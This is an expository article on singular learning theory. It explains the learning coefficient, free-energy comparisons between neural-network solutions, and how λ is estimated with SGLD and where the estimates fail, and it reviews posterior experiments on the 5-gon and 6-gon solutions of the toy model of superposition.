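# Does the learning coefficient predict which solution a small neural network adopts? The toy-model experiments

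## What the learning coefficient measures and what it is supposed to predict

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which different internal settings can produce exactly the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures a model's complexity by the size of the region around its best settings where the model predicts almost as well. Since 2023, researchers at the University of Melbourne, the research organization Timaeus and elsewhere have used a local version of λ to study which solution a network adopts during training when more than one would solve its task. They propose that the outcome depends on how well each solution fits the data, on its λ, and on how much data there is. Most tests of this proposal use networks so small that an experimenter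 can name the competing solutions in advance.

### Many settings, one function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which can be collected in a list w. Training adjusts w to lower the loss, a number computed from the network's outputs on examples. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the population loss is the average over the whole distribution they came from. The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step computes a small change in w that would lower the loss on a small random batch of examples, then makes that change. Training repeats this for thousands of steps.

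Bayesian inference treats the same network differently. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w fixed before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability that each w gives to the observed examples. Rescaling the result so that it sums to one gives the posterior. With n examples, the posterior density is proportional to the prior times exp(−n × training loss), provided that the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as many common losses are. Every w keeps some probability, and more data redistributes it, so inference does not follow a path through parameter space to a single w.

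Different values of w often give the same function. For example, a network with one neuron might multiply its input x by b, replace a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiply the result by a. With a = 2 and b = 3, the network returns 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Every other pair of positive numbers whose product is 6, such as a = 1 and b = 6, gives the same function. These pairs form a curve in the plane of all (a, b), and all points on the curve fit any dataset equally well.

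In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at Melbourne and a co-author of several papers in this field, explains that he finds such rescaling rather boring because a ReLU network has it whatever it has learned. The interesting freedom differs between solutions. If a solution leaves a neuron always at zero, the weights that carry its output onward can take any value, whereas a solution that uses the neuron has to fix them. Mathematicians call this freedom degeneracy. A model with it is singular, and a model without it is regular. Much of textbook statistics assumes a regular model, including the result that the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best parameter.

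### Measuring the slack by volume

Pick a solution and let w\* be its best setting, a local minimum of the population loss L. Draw a ball around w\* in which no setting has a lower loss. Then choose a small tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ through the way this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

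V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and V is proportional to ε^λ. A small λ then means the volume falls slowly as ε shrinks, so a wide range of settings does nearly as well as the best one.

The simplest case is a single parameter with loss w². The loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Tightening the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the w² interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the w⁴ interval only from about 0.63 to 0.2. The w⁴ valley has a flatter floor, so its coefficient is smaller.

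Suppose the loss is a sum of d squares, w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d². The settings within tolerance fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The loss of every regular model looks like this near its best setting, so λ is half the number of parameters at every solution and can't distinguish between solutions. In singular models, λ can vary between solutions. Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten parameters that looks like a sum of only eight squares near some minimum. Moving in the other two directions there doesn't change the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

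The logarithmic factor appears when flat directions cross. If the correct output of the one-neuron network is always zero and the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, the loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero along both the a-axis and the b-axis. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the area with a²b² below ε is 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is still 1/2, but m is now 2 because a cross has a larger near-optimal area around it than a line.

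One general method gives λ in all of these cases. By a theorem of algebraic geometry, under mild conditions, a suitable change of variables turns the excess loss near any point into a product of even powers of the new coordinates. If a coordinate appears in that product with exponent 2k, and in the volume factor from the change of variables with exponent h, it contributes the ratio (h+1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of these ratios. For w², h = 0 and k = 1, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, h = 0 and k = 2, so λ is 1/4. For w₁²w₂⁴, the two ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4.

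Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information: once the tolerance is small, each halving of it adds λ bits to the information needed to specify where the solution is. They warn that a low λ need not mean a simple algorithm in the everyday sense, and give a constructed example. A model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 returns w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16, so by this measure the table is much easier for the model to implement. They consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly, but this is a conjecture. λ depends on the architecture and the data, and exact values are known for only a few kinds of network, so most experiments estimate it by random sampling around a trained network.

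### From volume to free energy

Volume matters because the posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to the integral of the prior times exp(−n × training loss) over that region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so a region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. A difference of 1 in F corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

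A rough argument shows where λ comes in. A setting whose loss exceeds the best loss in the region by K has its weight cut by a factor exp(−nK). Settings with K far above 1/n hardly count, and settings with K below 1/n count almost in full. The integral is therefore about exp(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the best, which is V(1/n). Putting ε = 1/n into the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives

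F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

Watanabe proved the precise version, which *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) states with an additional random term that stays bounded as n grows. For a regular model, where λ = d/2, the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to choose between models. The new step is to apply the formula to regions within one model. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) does this and includes the log log n term in the constant, so that each solution has F ≈ nL + λ log n + c. The constant also includes the prior's density at the solution. Under a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, a solution with large weights has a higher c, regardless of n.

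One of the proof's technical conditions, a bound on how much the log-likelihood can fluctuate, holds automatically when the network can exactly represent the true source of the data, as in many synthetic tasks. For real data, Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is.

### Where two solutions change places

Suppose a network has a simple solution and an accurate one. Write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the accurate solution's loss, coefficient and constant minus those of the simple one. The two free energies are equal when

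n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

and the n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. A flip of the posterior's preference at that point is a Bayesian transition.

If the simple solution has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, the accurate one has loss 0.08 and λ = 8, and the constants are equal, the equation becomes 0.02 n = 3 log n. The crossing is then near n = 1,040.

| Examples n | F, simple (0.10, λ = 5) | F, accurate (0.08, λ = 8) | Posterior odds |
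|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.1 | 89.7 | about 5,700 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 135.3 | about 2 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 1,100 | 145.0 | 144.0 | about 2.7 to 1 for the accurate solution |
| 2,000 | 238.0 | 220.8 | about 30 million to 1 for the accurate solution |

At a little over 900 examples, the simple solution is still ten times as probable as the accurate one, but by about 1,175 the accurate one is ten times as probable. The crossing point depends on the differences in both loss and λ. Halving the loss difference from 0.02 to 0.01 would move the crossing to about 2,330 examples. With the original loss difference, halving the λ difference from 3 to 1.5 would move it to about 460.

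The crossing point also depends on the constant term, which theorists understand less well than λ. Raising the accurate solution's constant by 3 delays the crossing from n = 1,040 to about 1,215. For one pair of solutions in the small autoencoder that Chen and colleagues studied, whose weights form polygons, the predicted crossing was about 327 without the constants and about 380 with them. Some pairs never cross, because one solution has lower loss, lower λ and a lower constant, and so is favored at every n.

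Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the free-energy formula describes behavior as n goes to infinity, while a critical sample size is finite. Only an experiment can show whether 1,040 examples is enough to make the neglected terms negligible, and the answer depends on the model.

### Unequal losses and equal losses

In the worked example, more data favors the more accurate solution, because nL grows in proportion to n while λ log n grows much more slowly. Any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs any difference in λ. When two solutions differ in loss, we therefore expect a simple, somewhat inaccurate one at small n and a more complex, more accurate one at larger n.

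When the losses are equal, nL cancels and the difference in free energy is the difference in λ times log n. More data therefore increasingly favors the solution with the lower λ. With coefficients of 5 and 8 and equal constants, the odds in favor of the simpler solution grow as n³, reaching a billion to one at a thousand examples. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as determining which algorithm the posterior favors among alternatives of equal loss.

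If the constants are equal, the posterior favors the simpler solution from the start, so no switch occurs. For the posterior to switch from the complex solution to the simple one, the complex solution must have a lower constant. If its constant is lower by 18, for example, the posterior favors it until 3 log n reaches 18, at about 400 examples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) distinguishes "Type-A" transitions, in which loss falls and λ rises, from "Type-B" transitions, in which loss stays level and λ falls while the lower-order terms rise.

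Grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and begins to generalize only much later, looks like the equal-loss case. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, note that accepting more complexity in return for accuracy cannot explain a switch that lowers complexity, and they look for an explanation in the lower-order terms. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, compare the memorizing and generalizing solutions by the difference between their λ values, multiplied by log n.

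A network that has memorized its training set can match a generalizing one on training loss but has a much higher population loss. If λ and L refer to the population, the generalizing solution should therefore be preferred for its lower loss alone. The equal-loss analysis applies only if we treat the training set itself as the distribution to model. Cullen and colleagues explicitly make this choice, which fixes n, so an increase in n cannot cause a switch between solutions.

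### Examples are not training steps

The theorem describes how the posterior changes as n increases, which *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls Bayesian learning. SGD instead moves a single setting of w in small steps. In a typical grokking experiment the dataset is fixed, so the posterior stays the same while the network moves from one solution to another. The two processes are more alike when each batch contains fresh examples, because the number of examples seen then increases with the number of steps. Even then, SGD updates a single w rather than a distribution over all settings of w.

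To apply the theory to training, researchers treat the number of training steps as if it were the sample size n. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) states explicitly that SGD trajectories change with the number of steps much as the posterior changes with n. The evidence for this analogy is that the two look similar in experiments. Murfet told Filan that the analogy has no rigorous theoretical justification but yields testable predictions. Carroll and colleagues attribute the resemblance to an "as-yet-unknown principle". Lau and colleagues note in a footnote that λ's role in determining which solutions a model tends to learn is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it holds for SGD too. Cullen and colleagues decline to equate sample size with training time. In their account, λ determines which solution is statistically preferable, while the optimizer's dynamics determine when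 the network moves between solutions.

The analogy can fail because posterior probability can shift between regions however far apart they are, while SGD has to move through the parameter space between them. Chen and colleagues therefore accept that a Bayesian transition may have no matching training transition, meaning a move between the same two solutions during gradient descent. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian analysis of how an attention mechanism learns to copy, encounters the same problem in practice. Training without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, which cannot happen to a posterior at non-zero temperature, and the paper's theory agrees with training only because the procedure filters out the stuck runs.

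Another difference is that SGD begins from random initial weights, whose typical size can decide whether a network learns new features or reuses the ones it started with. The prior, which people often treat as the counterpart of the initial distribution, affects only the constant term of the free energy. When Filan raised this, Murfet guessed that differences in that term might be enough to explain the effect of initialization at realistic n, and said he had not worked on it.

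There are also reasons to expect SGD to behave somewhat like Bayesian updating. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, cites a derivation by Khan and Rue of SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to one Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives a more specific result about Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. Among settings that all have the minimum loss, the process is pulled from less degenerate regions toward more degenerate ones, and the pull becomes extremely strong near them. This is the equal-loss prediction, derived from a training-like process without letting n grow. However, the result covers deliberately added noise, and ordinary SGD has only the noise of its random batches.

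A more modest use of λ avoids most of these difficulties. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighborhood of each point on the training path as its own small Bayesian model. λ then describes the geometry around the network's current parameters, and a sudden change in λ suggests that the network has reorganized internally. This use does not involve predicting where SGD will go next, so an experiment that only tracks λ during training cannot count for or against the claim that λ predicts SGD's path.

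### What an experiment can check

The forecasting claim divides into three, and they differ in how much an experiment must know and in how much a success would prove.

1. **Which solution wins.** From the loss and λ of each candidate, the free energy ranks them at a given n. On the posterior one can check the ranking directly, by drawing samples and counting how many fall in each region. For training, one checks where the runs finish. A network that stays for good in a solution with higher free energy, with plenty of data and plenty of steps, counts against the claim.

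2. **In which direction the switch goes.** With unequal losses λ should rise as the loss falls, and with equal losses λ should fall. Only the signs of the differences matter, so rough estimates may do. Success in the unequal case is weak evidence, however. SGD lowers the loss by design, and older theories of stage-by-stage learning, worked out for networks without nonlinear operations, also have simple solutions coming before complex ones. A fall in λ at constant training loss is harder to explain in other ways.

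3. **When it happens.** For the posterior the prediction is a number, the critical sample size, and it requires the actual values of ΔL, Δλ and Δc. For SGD nobody has a rule that converts examples into steps, so an experimenter can test only comparisons: a smaller gap in loss or a larger gap in λ should delay the move from the simple solution to the accurate one.

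## Estimating the coefficient of a trained network, and when to trust the estimate

Most experiments estimate λ with a sampling method that Lau and colleagues devised. The method randomly perturbs the trained parameters, keeps them close to their trained values, and records how much the loss rises on average. Around a highly degenerate solution the loss barely rises, so the estimate, λ̂, is small.

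### From a free energy to an average loss

The free-energy formula suggests a direct route: take a region's free energy, subtract n times the loss at its best point, and divide by log n. But nobody can compute a region's free energy directly for a network with thousands of parameters. In 2013 Watanabe found a substitute. He weakened the influence of the data by a factor β = 1/log n, called the inverse temperature, which gives a broader posterior. The average of nL over that posterior equals the free energy to leading order. For a trained parameter w\*, this gives

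λ̂ = nβ × (average training loss of the sampled parameters − training loss at w\*)

The volume formula shows why this gives λ. A parameter setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by K has weight exp(−nβK), and when m is 1, the amount of parameter space with excess loss near K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The average of K is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For the loss w², the sampled values of w follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ is 1/2, which is the true value of λ.

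With a million examples, the factor nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives a λ̂ of about 72. Small errors in the measured loss therefore become sizeable errors in λ̂.

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate would have some error because the training examples are drawn at random. According to Lau and colleagues' expansion, this error is of the order of √(λ/(2 log n)) for n training examples. For λ = 8, that is about 0.76 with a thousand examples and 0.54 with a million. A difference of 3 between two solutions' coefficients is clearly larger than this error, but a difference of 0.5 may not be.

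### The sampler and its settings

λ describes the neighborhood of one solution, so the samples have to stay near w\*. Lau and colleagues keep them there with a pull of strength γ, which multiplies the weight of each setting by exp(−γ/2 × squared distance from w\*). They conjecture that the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable γ, but they have not proved it.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is Langevin dynamics with each gradient computed on a small batch. Starting at w\*, each step changes the parameters by

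Δw = (ε/2) × [−nβ × gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ(w\* − w)] + random noise of variance ε

where ε is the step size. The procedure discards the early steps, called the burn-in, and averages the batch losses over the rest. Lau and colleagues set β by the theory and tune the other settings, mostly from experience with the one family of deep networks whose coefficients they could check.

| Setting | Value in their checks | If too low | If too high |
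|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | 1/log n | samples reach far beyond the neighborhood | chance features of the dataset add more error |
| Pull γ | 1 | the sampler may wander into another, lower-loss region | the pull swamps the loss and hides its shape |
| Step size ε | 5×10⁻⁷ for small networks, 2×10⁻⁸ for the largest | samples have not spread out, so λ̂ is too low | λ̂ is too high, or the run diverges |
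| Number of steps | 10,000 to 50,000, keeping the last tenth | λ̂ is too low | only computing time is lost |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important of these. They recommend checking it with the acceptance rate, which measures how often an exact version of the sampler would accept the proposed steps, and they aim for 0.9 to 0.95. A lower rate means the steps are too large. In their appendix they advise a larger step in that case, which contradicts their explanation of the rate. They also plot the loss along the run and wait until it is flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

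The effect of γ is easy to calculate when the loss is a sum of squares. Suppose that moving a distance u in some direction raises the loss by a·u². In theory the direction adds 1/2 to λ however small a is, as long as it is not zero. Its contribution to λ̂ is

½ × 1 / (1 + γ/(2nβa))

This is close to 1/2 when a is far above γ/(2nβ) and close to zero when a is far below it. A direction along which the loss rises only slightly therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate unless there is enough data to bring γ/(2nβ) down to about a or lower.

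### Checks against known coefficients

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them, so they can compute only what a single matrix could. Their parameter space is still highly degenerate, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues ran the estimator on random deep linear networks with a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates agreed with the formula across the whole range, both when the estimator started from the true parameters and when it started, as in practice, from a minimum found by SGD.

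This check has a flaw that Lau and colleagues partly acknowledge. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all of a network's perfect solutions, but the experiments measured λ at a randomly chosen one, where it may be higher. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) avoided this problem by constructing perfect solutions whose own λ they could calculate exactly. Some were a network's most degenerate points, and others were more typical. They then compared plain SGLD with four variants at these solutions. The networks had up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate points but only about 10,000 for the typical ones, where the exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

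Plain SGLD was accurate at the typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps did not fix this. In the networks of about 10 million parameters, a significant fraction of runs diverged at step sizes large enough to bring the average error near zero. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter, one modeled on the optimizer RMSProp and one on Adam, were accurate over a wider range of settings. They also ranked pairs of solutions correctly more often in the larger networks. But both overestimated λ at typical points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

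They recommend the RMSProp version of SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its steps are too large, it returns absurd values or none. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning.

An estimator that is accurate on deep linear networks may not be accurate elsewhere. In these networks λ equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions, but in general it can be lower, as with the loss w⁴. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that the benchmark therefore misses some kinds of degeneracy. There is also no proof that the sampler converges. Existing convergence proofs for such samplers assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this fails for any deep linear network with more than one layer. *Exact Algebraic Computation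 of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that where λ is unknown, it is hard to tell whether a run has converged, and that tuning the settings can take a lot of computation.

### Low-rank networks and polynomials

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) ran the estimator on three families of small models of increasing size and chose the sampler settings for numerical stability.

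The first family multiplies a 100-dimensional input by two matrices, passing through a layer of r units. The matrices have 200r entries, but inserting any invertible r×r matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. That removes r² directions, so λ is half of 200r − r², or −0.5r² + 100r. Lakkapragada measured λ̂ at twenty values of r and fitted a curve with the terms −0.429r² + 87.3r.

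| r | Half the parameter count | Theory | Terms of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 950 | 830 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 3,295 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,444 |

The estimator clearly detects the redundancy, because at r = 100 the result is far from half the parameter count. The estimates follow the shape of the theoretical curve but are 11 to 13 percent too low, so Lakkapragada's statement that the fit matches theory cleanly is fair only for the shape. An error of that size would matter in predicting a critical sample size.

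The second family consists of polynomials in one variable, with inputs confined to an interval such as [−1, 1]. For each of twenty degrees d up to 1,000, Lakkapragada generated 500 examples from a random polynomial, trained a model on them, estimated λ, and repeated this ten times. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and different coefficients give different functions, so the model is regular and λ should be about d/2. The estimates were lower than this, and they fell further as the interval narrowed.

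Restricting the inputs to an interval leaves the true λ at (d + 1)/2. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree on an interval, however short, have identical coefficients, because their difference is zero at infinitely many points and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots. Lakkapragada is therefore mistaken in suggesting that the restriction makes the model singular by letting polynomials with different coefficients agree on the whole interval.

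Nearly flat directions explain the result better. Consider the polynomial 512x¹⁰ − 1280x⁸ + 1120x⁶ − 400x⁴ + 50x² − 1, which stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1]. Adding a thousandth of it to a trained model changes one coefficient by 1.28 and another by 1.12, but changes no output by more than 0.001. If the loss is the mean squared error, it rises by at most one millionth. With 500 examples, nβ is about 80, so this rise adds at most 0.00008 to the sampling exponent. The pull toward the trained point, with Lakkapragada's γ of 1, adds about 1.7. The pull therefore limits how far the sampler moves in this direction, and the direction contributes almost nothing to λ̂. Higher-degree models have more such directions. A narrower interval makes these directions even flatter, because high powers of a small x are tiny, which also explains the effect of the interval.

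Short runs may lower the estimates further. Lakkapragada's runs lasted 2,000 steps, and with a step size of 0.001 and γ = 1, the sampler needs on the order of 1,000 steps to spread out in a direction where only the pull toward the trained weights restrains it.

A second cause applies at high degrees, because the estimator uses the training loss, which depends only on the model's outputs at the 500 training inputs. A polynomial with more than 500 coefficients can change in some directions without altering any of those outputs, so the training loss is exactly flat in those directions. At most 500 directions can raise the loss, and each adds at most 1/2 to λ̂, so λ̂ should not exceed about 250, while the theoretical value at degree 1,000 is about 500. This redundancy comes from the size of the dataset and would disappear with more examples.

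If the restricted interval made the model singular, λ̂ would stay below d/2 however large n became. If nearly flat directions and the shortage of examples are responsible instead, λ̂ should rise toward d/2 as n grows, provided the runs are long enough. Lakkapragada kept n at 500, so his experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

His third family, autoencoders that compress 100 numbers through a layer of r units, gave estimates that rise almost exactly linearly with r. No one has an exact λ for these networks, so this result doesn't test the estimator's accuracy. The linear trend is also less surprising than he suggests. Each extra unit in the narrow layer adds about 256 weights, so the parameter count grows linearly too.

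### Negative estimates and unfinished training

λ cannot be negative, but λ̂ can. The estimate is negative whenever the sampled parameters have a lower average loss than the trained ones, which means that the sampler has found somewhere better than its starting point.

One cause is that the trained point is not a minimum. This is common when experimenters estimate λ at many checkpoints during training, since the network is only passing through most of them. The definition of λ assumes a local minimum, and elsewhere the sampler drifts downhill. If n = 100,000 and the loss falls along one otherwise flat direction with a constant slope of 0.0003, that direction alone lowers λ̂ by about 6.8 when γ is 1, and by about 0.7 when γ is 10, once the sampler has settled. λ̂ can therefore dip during training because of the slope of the loss, without any change in the degeneracy of any solution.

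The other cause of negative estimates can arise even at a true minimum, where Lau and colleagues report that a long run can wander into a region of lower loss. Very degenerate points are especially prone to this because little holds the sampler near them. Their λ is also small, so a slight error in the average loss is enough to push the estimate below zero. A larger γ, a smaller step or a shorter run reduces the wandering, but each can also cause an underestimate. For such cases Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, with smaller steps and a correspondingly longer run.

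### Comparing two solutions

Where the true λ is unknown, Lau and colleagues only compare estimates between models that share an architecture and differ in one respect. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, and used the same sampler settings within each comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. They removed negative and diverging estimates by hand, and say that these were too rare to change the curves. Comparing networks of different sizes would be much less reliable, because the sampler settings have to change with size.

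Comparing two solutions within one network avoids that problem, but the errors can still differ under identical settings. Plain SGLD underestimates λ most at the most degenerate points, so it tends to exaggerate the gap between a simple solution and a complex one. This preserves their ranking but shifts the predicted critical sample size. In the earlier example, with coefficients of 5 and 8, the posterior switched from the simple solution to the accurate one at about 1,040 examples. If the sampler estimated the simple solution's coefficient as 4 instead of 5, the predicted switch would move to about 1,460.

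*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. An estimate above the bound is too high, but one below it may still be wrong because the true value can be well under the bound.

Exact values are better than estimates where they exist. Cullen and colleagues derive them for networks that square their hidden values, and Chen and colleagues derive them for several solutions of their small autoencoder, including 7 for the five-cornered polygon and 8.5 for the six-cornered one. The standard theorems assume that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, but the loss is not analytic at the four-cornered solutions.

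## The toy model of superposition: what the Bayesian posterior prefers

In 2023 Chen and colleagues used their small autoencoder to test the free-energy formula against the posterior. The model has 18 parameters, few enough for a good sampler to explore the whole posterior rather than only the region around one solution. Its solutions are regular polygons, which a program can recognize and count.

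### Six features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues introduced the model in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This one takes six numbers, the features, and compresses them to a point in the plane by multiplying them by a matrix W with two rows and six columns. It then multiplies by the transpose of W to get six numbers back, adds a number called a bias to each, and applies ReLU:

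f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has 12 entries and b has six, which makes 18 parameters.

In Chen and colleagues' version, each example has only one active feature, chosen at random from the six, with a strength μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over the six numbers and averaged over the examples.

Each feature i has a column of W, which we can draw as an arrow Wᵢ in the plane. When feature i has strength μ, output j is ReLU(μ Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). Output i should be μ and the other five should be zero. Two features interfere when their arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, because the dot product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is then positive and each feature also produces a signal in the other's output. At wider angles the dot product is negative, and ReLU removes the negative result.

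Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, reproduce four features perfectly. With a fifth arrow, at least two must be less than 90 degrees apart, so their features interfere. Spreading the arrows evenly keeps the interference small, and their tips form a regular polygon, or k-gon. Negative biases cancel part of the interference, and longer arrows make up for the signal that the biases remove.

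In the 5-gon solution, the arrows have length 1.17 and the biases are −0.28. When one feature is at full strength, the network outputs 1.09 for it and wrongly outputs 0.14 for each of its two neighbors. A feature weaker than about 0.21 produces no output. The sixth feature has no arrow, so the network always returns zero for it. In the 6-gon, every feature has an arrow, but the arrows are more crowded. They have length 1.32, and the biases are −0.62. The network outputs 1.13 for a full-strength feature and 0.25 for each neighbor, and features weaker than about 0.35 produce no output.

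The average of μ² is 1/3 and each feature occurs in one example out of six, so omitting a feature adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. The 5-gon omits one feature, which accounts for about four fifths of its total loss of 0.0687. The 6-gon reproduces each feature less accurately than the 5-gon reproduces its five, but its total loss is lower, at 0.0482.

### The plus and minus variants

A feature without an arrow still has a bias. If the bias is negative, the feature's output is always zero. If it is positive, the output is a positive constant, and the best constant is the feature's average value, 1/12. Chen and colleagues mark each positive bias of this kind with a plus. The 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon that outputs 1/12 for the missing feature, which lowers its loss slightly.

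A minus marks a corner of the polygon whose bias is so negative that its output stays at zero, even when its own feature is at full strength. Chen and colleagues found such variants only among the 4-gons. A 4⁻-gon reproduces three features, and a 4-gon with four minuses returns zero for everything. A 4-gon can have up to two pluses and up to four minuses, which gives 15 kinds of 4-gon. With the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, there are 18 known families of solutions. Chen and colleagues proved that all of them are critical points, where the gradient of the population loss is zero, but they do not claim to have found every critical point.

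For the three solutions with the lowest loss they derived λ exactly:

| Solution | λ | Population loss | Prior's contribution to the constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | at least 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

### Counting free directions

Near each of the three solutions, the loss is approximately a sum of squares, so λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises.

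Rotating the whole 6-gon changes no dot product, so one of the 18 directions leaves the loss unchanged. Moving in any of the other 17 raises the loss, so λ is 17/2, or 8.5.

The 5-gon can also rotate, and the missing feature gives it three more free directions. Two come from the sixth arrow, which can be any sufficiently short vector because the negative biases still keep the unwanted outputs at zero. The third comes from the sixth bias, which can be any negative number. Only 14 directions raise the loss, so λ is 7. Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon removes the three extra free directions, and each one removed adds 1/2 to λ.

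The 5⁺-gon loses the same three degrees of freedom in another way. Its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12, and because that bias is positive, the ReLU no longer zeroes out the effects of a short arrow, so the sixth arrow must have length zero. The 5⁺-gon's λ is therefore 8.5, the same as the 6-gon's, although it represents only five features.

### The predicted switch

Chen and colleagues gave each parameter a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior density at a solution is proportional to exp(−½ × the sum of the squared parameters), so half that sum enters the constant term. The 6-gon has more arrows than the 5-gon, and they are longer, so its sum is larger and the prior density there is about 16 times lower.

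From the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the differences are

- ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055
- Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5
- Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535

and the critical sample size solves

−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0

which gives n = 601. At 500 examples the formula favors the 5-gon by about 6 to 1, and at 700 it favors the 6-gon by about 6 to 1.

Without the prior's contribution, the equation gives n = 445, so the prior accounts for about a quarter of the predicted sample size. Changing Δc by 1 moves the crossing by about 55 examples.

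The 5⁺-gon should never have the highest posterior probability. It has a lower loss than the 5-gon and becomes more probable than it at about 1,590 examples, but by then the 6-gon is far more probable than both. This prediction follows from the same three columns of the table and is another test of the formula.

### The posterior samples

To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a standard method that uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space. For each dataset, they ran six chains (separate sampling runs) from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,000 steps after a burn-in of 500, and they kept every tenth step, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset. They repeated this with ten datasets at each n and averaged the results.

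They then sorted the samples by the number of positive biases and the number of corners on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around the tips of the arrows. The share of samples in each class estimates the posterior probability of that solution. The 5-gon was most probable up to about 600 examples, and the 6-gon became most probable between 600 and 700. The 5⁺-gon appeared throughout that range with much lower probability.

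Sorting samples by their number of corners sometimes misclassifies them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A sample with five corners might be far from any true 5-gon, or might belong to a solution that nobody has described. To check, they removed differences due only to rotation or column order, then plotted the samples with t-SNE, which places similar points close together in two dimensions. They then inspected samples from each cluster by eye. The largest clusters were real 5-gons at n = 500 and real 6-gons at n = 700. Some of the 5-gons had a short sixth arrow, as we would expect from the count of free directions.

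Below 400 examples, however, they advise against reading much into the comparison, because the posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from every known solution or close to the border between two classes. High-loss variants of the 4-gon, which the main classification leaves out, also make up a noticeable share of the samples.

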